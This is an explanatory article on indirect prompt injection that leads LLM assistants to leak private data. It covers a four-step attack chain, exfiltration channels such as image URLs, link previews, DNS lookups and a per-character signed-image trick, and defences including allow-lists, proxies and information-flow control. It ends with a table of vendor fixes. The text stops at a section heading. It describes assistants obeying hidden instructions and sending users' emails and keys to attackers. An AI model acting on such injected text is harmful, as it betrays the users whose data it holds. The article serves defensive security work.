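# The order and cost of defences against data theft by prompt injection

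## How does a prompt injection turn into stolen data?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that reads and writes text in assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The attacker places instructions in something the assistant will later read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The aim is often exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. In an account of its own defences, Microsoft says that indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that outsiders report to it, and that data theft is one of the results researchers have demonstrated most widely.

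The term "prompt injection" is older than the indirect form of the attack. Simon Willison, a programmer who has tracked these attacks since 2022, recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. Early work on malicious prompts assumed that the user typed them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the indirect version in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They hid instructions in a web page's invisible comments and let Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, read the page. In one session, a researcher played a journalist who had asked about the weather. The chatbot turned the conversation to the journalist's work and then to their real name, and offered a link whose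 address contained a scrambled form of that name. The injected instructions were to be persuasive and avoid suspicion, and they didn't include a script for the conversation.

Criminals now use prompt injection too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign analysed by the security firm Barracuda. The emails contained a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make the assistant summarising the inbox present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how far the campaign had spread, and the campaign aimed to get the recipient to open the message, not to make the assistant leak data. Security researchers carried out the thefts described below as demonstrations against commercial products.

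### One email, from inbox to attacker

For example, an employee might use a mail program that includes an AI assistant. An attacker sends her a message with instructions for the assistant in white text on a white background. She never opens it, but later she asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The program fetches her recent messages, including the attacker's, and passes them to the model with her request. The model follows the attacker's instructions. It copies passages from her other emails onto the end of an image address on the attacker's server and puts that image into its summary.

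The next step relies on ordinary web software. Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and pictures, which the program then renders, or turns into a displayed page. To display a picture, the browser must request it from the server named in the picture's address, and the request includes the rest of the address. The stolen text therefore reaches the attacker's server whether or not a picture comes back. The employee sees her summary, perhaps with a one-pixel-wide image in it.

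The email program Superhuman had almost exactly this flaw. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a report by PromptArmor, a security firm that tests AI products, describes an injection that presented the attacker's web form as a way for the user to give feedback on the search results. One response from the assistant leaked the full text of several sensitive emails, and PromptArmor also extracted parts of more than 40 emails with a single response. Superhuman had a Content Security Policy (CSP), which tells the browser which sites a web page may load images and other resources from. But the list included the Google domain that hosts Google Forms, and a form accepts answers written into its address, so a site Superhuman trusted could pass data to a stranger.

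PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. Security researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because the victim only has to use the assistant normally. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* shows the same route working in OpenAI's Codex after a user asked it to triage their email. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also used an image address as its last step.

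### The attack chain

The example contains four steps, and all of them must succeed for data to be stolen.

1. The model reads untrusted text. The attacker needs a way to write into some source that the assistant draws on. Microsoft points out that a plain text file is enough, and that images, audio and video can carry instructions once a model accepts them. Barracuda often found attackers hiding the text in HTML comments, invisible styling, Base64 encoding or zero-width characters. Concealment helps against a human reader, but the Superhuman attack would have worked with visible text in an unopened email.

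2. The model obeys the text. The wording has to pass for a legitimate request. Model output varies from one run to the next, so an injection that fails once may succeed on another attempt.

3. Private data is in reach. While it is following the attacker's instructions, the model must have access to something worth stealing, such as other emails, the chat history or a connected account. PromptArmor found unsafe image rendering in Grammarly's document assistant as well, but rated the danger there as lower, because that assistant appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions. Superhuman Go, a sister product, could read a web page and search the user's Gmail in the same task, and an injection on a reviews site was enough to leak financial figures from an email.

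4. A channel carries the data out. An exfiltration channel is any route by which data can leave the system, and the image address is only one of several.

Some other harms need fewer steps. Mascellino describes an invoice email with hidden text instructing the summarising assistant to list a false change to a vendor's payment details as a priority action. This attack needs only the first two steps because the employee then sends the money herself, so closing every exfiltration channel would not affect it.

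Willison argues that theft requires three capabilities, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. These correspond to steps three, one and four. The list omits obedience because Willison assumes that a model will sometimes follow an attacker's text. A team can therefore use the trifecta to test a system's design without knowing of any particular attack. GitHub's connector for AI assistants failed this test because it could, on its own, read public issues that anyone may file, open the user's private code repositories, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

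Willison's post lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. In his running log of such cases, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison argues that the only reliable prevention is to remove one of the three capabilities, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. Access to private data is often the reason for having the assistant, and untrusted text can arrive by too many routes to keep it out.

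### Why models follow text they should only read

The attack can continue past step two because a model cannot reliably tell its user's request from a sentence in an email. This is difficult because an application joins its standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved text into one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the model predicts what comes next.

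*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why SQL injection was easier to fix. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so developers could use parameterised queries to keep the user's text separate from the command and ensure that the database never runs it. A language model has no such division for developers to enforce. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

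Developers mark which passages come from the user and which come from a tool such as a web search, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the models they examined identified the speaker mainly by how the text sounded, even when the labels showed otherwise. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, keeping the malicious command the same and varying the words around it. The success rate rose from 2% where the model's internal state showed the least confusion between that command and the user's own words to 70% where it showed the most. They took their internal measurements on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

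Newer models can be harder to fool. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *CellShock*, a report on Anthropic's Claude for Excel, found that the newly added Claude Opus 4.5 resisted injection much better than Sonnet 4.5, but did not find it immune. The firm's attack still worked on Sonnet 4.5. Better training makes step two succeed less often, but an attacker who can keep sending emails needs only one to work.

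### The ways out

Microsoft distinguishes four exfiltration channels:

- Images: the model writes an image address that contains the data, and the browser requests it during rendering.
- Clickable links: the model writes a link with the data in its address, and the data leaves if the user clicks.
- Tool calls: the model sends the data out directly with a tool, for example one that can write to public code repositories.
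- Covert channels: the model reveals data through some observable effect of its actions, so that calling a tool or not calling it can signal a single bit.

A case from July 2026 suggests that the covert channel is fast enough to matter. Willison describes how Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Anthropic's Claude. Claude's web tool would not open an address that the model had composed, but it would follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and the model spelled out the answers by following those links.

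Security researchers have demonstrated three further channels:

- Link previews: PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* shows that apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a link automatically to display a preview, so that data in the address leaves without a click.
- Generated files: in the Claude for Excel attack, PromptArmor had the assistant write a spreadsheet formula that loaded an outside image, with figures from a confidential financial model in the image's address.
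- Code execution: Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code Execution Runtime* (2026) describes data leaving ChatGPT's supposedly isolated code environment inside lookups of domain names, a hole that OpenAI had fully closed by 20 February 2026.

In Check Point's demonstrations, the victim pasted in a malicious prompt or opened a malicious custom version of ChatGPT, rather than receiving the instructions by email. The case still matters for the catalogue because the environment blocked ordinary internet connections but allowed name lookups as part of its normal operation.

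The software that contacts the outside server also varies by channel. It may be the user's browser, a messaging service, a spreadsheet program or the machine that runs the model's code. A CSP governs what a browser loads for a particular web page. It does not affect a preview that Telegram fetches or a formula that Excel evaluates, so if a team has blocked only the image channel in its own web page, the same data may still leak through another channel.

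### Kinds of control and families of defence

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic controls. A probabilistic control makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not stop all of them. Microsoft's Spotlighting, for example, marks or encodes retrieved text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. A deterministic control always blocks a defined action, such as loading images from any outside server, whatever the model outputs. Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where they are available, but notes that deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection remains an open research problem.

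A deterministic control is guaranteed to block only what its rules forbid. Superhuman's content security policy (CSP) limited the sites from which the browser could load images, but the data left through one of the allowed sites. If a control's designers mistakenly allow a route by which data can leave, the control will fail every time an attacker uses that route.

Defences against this theft fall into three families. One family removes exfiltration channels, above all automatic image loading. It also includes egress controls, which use ordinary code or the network to limit the outside addresses a system may contact, often by refusing any destination not on an allow-list. These controls act on step four and can be deterministic.

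Detectors are pattern filters or trained classifiers meant to catch the attack itself by labelling inputs, outputs or requests as malicious or harmless. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for instance, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages, and Microsoft updates it as new techniques appear. Detectors are probabilistic, and their value depends on how many attacks they miss and how much harmless material they flag.

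The remaining defences redesign the system so that untrusted text cannot control where private data goes, even if a model obeys that text. Model separation uses one model without tools to read untrusted text and another, which never sees that text, to use the tools. Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and ordinary code blocks any action that would send data somewhere its labels don't allow. Microsoft's research system FIDES applies information-flow control to assistants that use tools.

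## When does a control break the attack on its own?

A control breaks the attack chain on its own if the theft fails even when every other control has failed and the model obeys the attacker. The test is this strict because most products run several defences at once, so when an attack fails it is hard to know which defence stopped it, or whether the model happened to ignore the injection.

Cutting the network connection is the clearest example of a control that breaks the attack on its own. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a model on a machine without network access cannot send data out by itself, even if someone has trained it to. A line in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) telling the model to ignore commands in emails is the clearest example of a control that fails this test, because it has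 no effect once the model obeys the attacker.

Vendors increasingly design products on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Microsoft tries to build products in which injections that get past its defences do no harm. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer uses ordinary software to cap the refunds.

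*Assume-compromise evaluation* is a practical way to run the test. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on a security layer for AI agents, describes a test program that leaves the model out and sends harmful tool calls straight to the controls, as a fully hijacked agent would. In preliminary runs with the model included, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request with the security layer on or off, so those runs could not measure what the layer added. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied in a brief manual test. An assume-compromise evaluation cannot test safety instructions in a prompt, because they work only by influencing the model.

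The table applies the test to seven common controls. The numbers refer to the steps of the attack chain: the model reads untrusted text (1), it follows instructions in that text (2), it has access to private data (3), and a channel carries the data out (4).

| Control | Step it cuts | Does it break the chain on its own? | Channels it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened system prompt | 2, some of the time | No. It works only if the model follows it. | All |
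| Input classifier | 1, when it recognises the attack | No. A missed attack meets no further obstacle. | All |
| Image blocking | 4, for images only | Only if the assistant has no other channel | Clickable links, link previews, tool calls, generated files, code execution, covert channels |
| Destination allow-list | 4, for the requests it covers | Yes, if it covers every outgoing request and no permitted site passes data on | Permitted sites that relay data; requests from software the list does not govern, such as a messaging app |
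| Model separation | 3 and 4: the model that reads the attacker's text has no tools to fetch or send data | Yes for tool calls, if the attacker's text never reaches the model with tools | Images and links in the reading model's answer, if that model also has private data |
| Removed data access | 3 | Yes, for the data removed | All, for whatever data remains |
| User approval | 4, for actions that need approval | Only if the user spots the bad request and refuses it | Anything that happens without asking, such as image loading |

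A deterministic control does not always break the attack on its own. Blocking images, for example, fails whenever another channel is open. Removing access to data works even if every channel stays open, but it protects only the data the team has removed access to.

### Steps and channels

Attack trees are a standard way for security engineers to work out which controls matter. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) draws an attack as a goal with the ways of reaching it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives (OR nodes). For example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock or by learning the combination. Other branches have several parts that must all succeed (AND nodes). To overhear the combination, the burglar has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination in it.

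The four steps of the attack chain form an AND node, so the theft succeeds only if every step does. Suppose the attacker's text reaches the model in 90% of attempts, the model obeys it in half of those cases, and private data and an open channel are always available. The theft then succeeds in 45% of attempts (0.9 × 0.5 × 1 × 1). A control that reduces any one of these factors to zero prevents the theft, however weak the defences at the other steps. OpenAI uses a shorter version of this rule for ChatGPT, in which an attacker needs both a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

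Step four contains an OR node because the attacker needs only one open channel. If a defence closes only one, the attacker can switch to another, as the burglar does in Schneier's example of a safe. The cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. The defender pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The cheapest such attack then costs only $60,000, because the burglar can hire thugs to make threats instead. Similarly, blocking images may move an attacker to clickable links. This still helps, because the victim now has to click, but the attack remains possible.

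Willison calls the ways a tool could send data out "almost limitless", and a product that tries to block them all gives up many features. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for an optional ChatGPT setting, describes what users lose. Browsing falls back to cached pages, ChatGPT may not display images, and deep research and agent mode stop working. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, and users can't give code written in its Canvas editor access to the network. Injections can still reach the model and distort its answers, because the setting acts only on step four. Even then, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data won't get out. Data may still leave through enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex.

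Matsuoka uses the term "cut set" for a group of controls that together block every route to the attacker's goal. He applies it to a different threat, hidden instructions that lie dormant across many agents, but the idea also applies to data theft. An image filter, a link filter and an egress control on tools might form a cut set for one assistant, although none of them would pass the independence test alone.

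### When two layers fail together

How close two imperfect detectors come to matching one reliable control depends on how often they miss the same attacks. Suppose each stops 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second detector stops 90% of what the first one missed, and 1% of all attacks get through. If both miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one detector.

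Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10%, the formula gives 1% + 9% × ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get through, more than five times the 1% for independent layers. The formula assumes that both layers judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards against jailbreaking and could not show that any pair failed independently, partly because some harmful requests were easier to get past every safeguard. Something similar could apply to injections.

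Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks that approve or block an agent's actions both miss an action they should block. The test set included 560 such actions. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Yang also paired one of the judges with 174 text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% alone. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

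This supports combining different kinds of detector, though not very strongly. Yang's formal test did not establish independence, and no attacker adapted to the checks. The rule layer missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that the rules had not been written for. Yang also found that a detector's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

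An adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and changes the attack until it works, is a harder test. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a pair of defences with a stack of four others on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against a fixed set of attacks, the pair let 0.4% succeed and the stack let none succeed. When the researchers tailored attacks to each complete set of defences, 8% succeeded against each. A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent has stopped working. With the stack of four, the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 31 of 40 with the pair.

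Controls outside the model have held up better under this pressure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker that rewrote its prompts over as many as 500 rounds to extract secrets from a system prompt. Security instructions in the prompt failed at round 49, and every other defence that relied on a model failed within 300 rounds. A filter in ordinary code, which blocked any response containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the scoring program also looked for exact matches, so a secret the model had encoded or reworded could have passed both the filter and the scorer. The attacks came directly from the user, not from a retrieved document. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

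### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay tested several kinds of control against the theft itself. They built an agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and ran it entirely on local machines. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The software fetched the page and put its title, description and text in the model's input, alongside private data such as an access key. The agent could make web requests, so the exfiltration channel was a tool call. Instructions on the page presented the theft as a routine connection check. The researchers counted the requests that reached their own collection server.

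The instructions were in the page's title, description, body or link text, and they told the agent to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times, for 480 runs in total. A request reached the collection server in 423 of these runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. The paper's headline figure of 0.89 matches the redirect runs alone.

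The final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, and Lan and colleagues conclude that safety checks on the answer would miss these attacks. This is reasonable because the secret left through a tool call and the answer contained no trace of it. However, the researchers inferred the figure from the answers and did not run a checker.

They then tested defences in one setting, with the instructions in the page body, no redirects and the secret sent whole. Each row below covers 30 runs.

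| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted the request | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Redirect detection | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy detection | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

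The hardened prompt lowered leakage from 1.000 to 0.667. But if each attempt has a two-thirds chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. When tags were added to the hardened prompt, leaks fell from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The allow-list row comes closest to showing that a control can stop the attack on its own. The model obeyed the attacker in all 30 runs, but the allow-list blocked every request. The researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list, and they note that data could still leave through a listed site that is compromised or redirects requests.

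The redirect check also stopped every attack, but it was mostly a blocklist. It refused bare numerical addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect". The attack's path contained "collect", so an attacker who renamed it and used an ordinary domain would probably get through. This result is therefore much weaker evidence of protection against adaptive attackers than the allow-list's result.

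The experiment did not test entropy detection, although the last column makes it look just as successful. Entropy measures how unpredictable a string of characters is, and random access keys usually score high. The filter was meant to block high-scoring values in web addresses, but the model made no attempts in those 30 runs, so there was nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such values because the monitoring was active. However, the filter checks requests after the model has written them, and they describe no way for the model to have known about it. The row with all defences combined has the same problem.

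The keyword filter blocked all seven attempts, but with so few attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence. The paper attributes the low number of blocks to the model sometimes encoding or reformatting the secret. If that were the whole explanation, some of those disguised requests should have passed the filter and reached the server, but none did.

The experiment also favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the model's input, the standing instructions were minimal, and Lan and colleagues tested only one small model. They argue that larger models might be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions better, but they did not test this. The refusals in the *Parallax* runs suggest the opposite. OpenAI also says most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, although one email attack reported in 2025 worked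 half the time in testing. The 88% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in a current product. The attacks were also simple and explicit, so the zeros in the table don't show how the filters would perform against a more careful attacker.

An attacker can try to avoid detection by splitting the secret across several requests. When the injected instructions asked for four pieces, a request reached the server in 77% of runs, compared with 99% when the secret was sent whole. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Lan and colleagues present this as a gain in stealth, though some of the fall may reflect a small model failing at a harder task. They report a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests, which is impossible under their definition because those three include the first. They don't report how often all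 four pieces arrived, so we can't tell how often an attacker would recover the whole secret.

The researchers never ran the split attack against the filters, but it would probably beat both at once, as in the 10% case above. Each piece in the paper's example is four characters long, and the entropy filter ignores values of ten characters or fewer. The keyword filter looks for terms such as "password" and "api_key", which such a short piece would rarely contain. The allow-list would block all four pieces because it does not depend on what a request contains.

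## What does turning off image and link rendering fix, and what does it cost?

In the email example, the data leaves only when the browser requests an image address that the model wrote. A team can therefore close this channel without changing the model, by changing the display code so that image addresses in answers never trigger a request. Some vendors have done this within days, but their fixes differ in how much they block and how much users lose.

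### Six restrictions, from strictest to loosest

| Restriction | Where it runs | What it guarantees | Work needed | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | The program's display code | The program creates no images or links from an answer | Small: switch off Markdown, HTML and automatic linking | Headings, tables, pictures, clickable sources |
| No external images or links | A filter between the model and the display | Nothing in the displayed answer leads outside the product | Small, if the filter parses the answer properly | Outside pictures and clickable sources |
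| No external images | The same filter | No picture in an answer contacts an outside server | Small | Outside pictures only |
| Image allow-list | The same filter | Pictures come only from listed sites | Small at first, then regular review of the list | Pictures from other sites |
| CSP | The user's browser | The page loads images only from listed sites, even if the filter missed one | One rule, plus an inventory of every site the page needs | Anything on the page that comes from an unlisted site |
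| Image proxy | The vendor's server | The browser contacts only the proxy; what leaks depends on what the proxy will fetch | A separate service to build and run | Little |

Users usually lose more when links are removed than when images are, because assistants that answer from the web or from company files use links to show their sources. But if a team removes only images, an attacker can still steal data when the user clicks a link, and the attacker chooses the link's text. Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Amazon's workplace assistant to write a "Sign In" link that carried a summary of the user's messages. Amazon fixed this by replacing every address in the assistant's answers with a short notice, much as Microsoft did in Microsoft 365 Chat.

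According to Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, Gemini does not display external images but allows clickable links. Google closed a report about the links in October 2025 after four days, marking a fix as infeasible. Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service already lists as malicious, but this doesn't help against a domain the attacker has just registered.

A filter and a CSP overlap, but a team has good reason to use both. The filter is the team's own code and may miss an image, while the browser applies the CSP to whatever reaches the page. A CSP controls what the page loads but not where users go when they click a link, and it doesn't protect a phone app that displays answers outside a web page.

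### Why an image proxy can still leak

An image proxy fetches pictures on the browser's behalf, which hides the user's IP address from the outside server. But a proxy that fetches any URL on request still sends that server the full URL, including any stolen text in it, and the attacker can read the text in the server's log.

GitHub's proxy, Camo, was much stricter. When someone commits a file containing an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a cryptographically signed Camo address. Camo rejects addresses without a valid signature, and a model can't produce one while writing an answer. GitHub's CSP also blocked images from domains that GitHub didn't own.

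Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher got past both controls in June 2025. The researcher had GitHub sign a separate image address for each letter and symbol, then put the list in an invisible comment on a proposed code change. GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat, followed the comment's instructions and spelled out private text as a row of invisible images. As Camo fetched the images, the researcher's server received the text one character at a time. The researcher used this method to steal the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project.

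An attacker who can't write a new address can still send new data by choosing addresses from a fixed list, which the design assumed was impossible. With N addresses, each request can carry up to log₂N bits. A list covering 64 characters gives 6 bits, or one character, per image, so a 40-character access key takes 40 images. Signing made the leak slower and more awkward but didn't stop it. GitHub fixed this by no longer displaying images in Copilot Chat at all.

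*Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags* (Chi, 2026) proposes a safer proxy that fetches only from an allow-list of domains, refuses redirects and strips the query string (the part of an address after the question mark). Most of the protection comes from the allow-list, because an attacker can also put data in the path or the subdomain, and CamoLeak's ready-made addresses would work without a query string. Chi, who writes for the vendor Archestra, calls such a proxy a "mini-project" that nobody ships in the first week.

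### Filtering after parsing and before display

A filter has to check the same structure that the browser will act on. GitLab Duo, the assistant on the code-hosting service GitLab, displayed its answers line by line as they arrived, and its display code turned partial answers into live HTML too early. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* explains that this was dangerous because the same HTML can be a harmless example inside a code block or a live image outside one, and a program can't reliably tell which until it has parsed the surrounding text.

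GitLab's code passed answers through DOMPurify, a widely used library for cleaning HTML. DOMPurify is good at removing scripts, but by default it keeps image, form and link tags, and this theft needs only an image tag. GitLab blocked such tags when they pointed outside its own domain. The change was small, and Willison describes it as one added function that restricts links and images to trusted domains.

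The safe order is to parse a complete block of the answer, check every address in it, and only then display it. Removing an image after the browser has received its address is too late, because the browser may already have requested it. A program can still stream its answers this way, but each block appears a little later.

Asking the user too late causes the same problem. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack in which an injection hidden in a CV made the assistant add an image to a hiring tracker. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but it had already saved the edit, so the browser sent the salary expectations and candidate notes before the user could answer. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) reports a one-click theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot in which timing also played a part.

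The filter must also parse each address correctly. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a check on the assistant's web-fetching tool that accepted an outside address because a trusted domain's name appeared later in it. The monitoring product Grafana had a similar weakness in its image check, which Security Buzz's *How GrafanaGhost Turned Your Observability Stack Into an Exfiltration Engine* attributes to an address form that the check didn't recognise as external. Grafana Labs patched the image renderer but told SecurityWeek that an attack would have needed user interaction and that it had no evidence of exploitation.

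### The record of fixes, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft had already fixed data theft through images in Bing Chat when Rehberger reported the same flaw in Claude in July 2023. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes how Claude stopped loading images automatically and displayed a "Show Image" button instead. Users could still view images, but they had to decide whether to load them and might not recognise a dangerous one.

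OpenAI at first declined to fix ChatGPT. It later added a check, described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, in which the web app asks an OpenAI server whether an image address is safe. OpenAI did not publish the rules. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine loaded, enough to leak short pieces of text slowly. The iPhone app had no check, because OpenAI had to add it to each app separately. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) found that the server always approved links on Bing's domain, even though Bing's search links redirect to any site that Bing has indexed. Tenable reported this in December 2024, and OpenAI had not resolved it when Tenable published.

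In 2024 the flaw appeared in programming tools. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* notes that the case closely resembled the original Bing demonstration. According to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, GitHub fixed the flaw by blocking images from untrusted domains.

Several more coding assistants had the flaw in 2025. These tools can often read the files where developers keep access keys, so an injection can fetch a key and then leak it. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph fixed its tool promptly, and VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* reports a fix in the Continue extension. VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak* found the same flaw in CodeGPT and reports no action from the vendor.

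| Product | Reported | Fixed | Time taken | What the vendor changed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, web app | Early April 2023 | December 2023, in part | About 8 months | Images need a server's approval | Embrace The Red |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 14 days | Images load only after a click | Embrace The Red |
| Amazon Q | 4 December 2023 | 29 December 2023 | 25 days | Removed all links | Embrace The Red |
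| Google NotebookLM | December 2023 | 18 April 2024 | About 4 months | Not described | Willison |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | By 16 June 2024 | At most 112 days | Blocked images from untrusted domains | Willison |
| GitLab Duo | 12 February 2025 | By 22 May 2025 | At most 99 days | Blocked tags that point outside GitLab | Legit Security |
| Amp Code | 14 June 2025 | Date not given | "Quickly" | Not described | Embrace The Red |
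| Copilot Chat on GitHub's site | June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | About 2 months | Removed all images | Legit Security |
| Superhuman | 5 December 2025 | 8 December 2025 | 3 days | Disabled the vulnerable features, then patched them | PromptArmor |
| Notion AI | 24 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 14 days | Secured the assistant's document edits | PromptArmor |
| Codex | 21 April 2026 | By 21 May 2026 | At most 30 days | Not described | PromptArmor |

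These figures are elapsed time, not hours of work, and much of the delay had little to do with engineering. HackerOne, which screens Notion's vulnerability reports, closed PromptArmor's report as not applicable before Notion saw it. Notion fixed the flaw on the day PromptArmor published. Google fixed NotebookLM two days after Willison wrote about it. Embrace The Red's *Cline* describes a report of a flaw in another coding assistant. After 35 days nobody appeared to have examined the report, and after 90 days the flaw was still open.

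Some vendors don't accept that this is a flaw. Microsoft told Checkmarx in November 2025 that a data leak through images in Copilot Chat was not a security vulnerability, because it required several non-default user actions and did not reproduce reliably. That month, Willison noted that Google had classed image rendering in Antigravity, its programming tool, as intended behaviour.

ChatGPT was still loading some outside images in May 2026. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* showed that when a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page, the page could place an attacker's image in the answer. Loading the image gave the attacker's server the user's network address, browser type and the time of the answer. Permiso did not show any private chat text leaving this way, so the finding is much less serious than the Superhuman theft. Permiso also used the method to display a QR code that sends the user's phone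 to an attacker's site. OpenAI marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one.

### Superhuman and the trusted domain

Superhuman's CSP failed because it permitted the domain that hosts Google Forms. A list of permitted sites is safe only if requesting a picture from a listed site cannot pass data to that site's users. This is usually true, because browsers fetch pictures with GET requests and normally submit data with POST requests. But Google Forms also accepts answers through GET requests, so Google stored the browser's request for a picture as a form response.

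A CSP that names only a domain allows requests to a stranger's form on that domain as well as to the company's own documents. Blocking all external images would have stopped this attack, and so would a proxy that stripped query strings, because the query string contained the form's answers.

According to PromptArmor's timeline, Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on 8 December and deployed a first patch the next day. It patched other parts of its products on 18 December. PromptArmor reported further findings on 5 January 2026, and the last listed patches followed on 11 January. Superhuman took three days to stop the known attack and 37 days to complete the full repair.

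Other vendors had made similar mistakes with their allow-lists. Willison records that Google's Bard allowed images from any Google subdomain, including one where anyone can run a small script, and that the writing assistant Writer allowed a hosting network where anyone can publish. He also describes how Salesforce's CSP still listed a domain whose registration had expired, which researchers then registered. OpenAI's Codex leaked emails through a Google form three months after PromptArmor published the Superhuman case. A team that keeps an allow-list has to check whether an outsider could receive data through each listed site, and recheck as those sites change.

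Superhuman Mail also had a vulnerability that no change to rendering would have fixed. Its assistant could open any web address to answer a question, so an injection could make it send email text directly to the attacker's server. OpenAI tries to prevent this kind of leak by checking the addresses an agent fetches.

### When another program fetches the address

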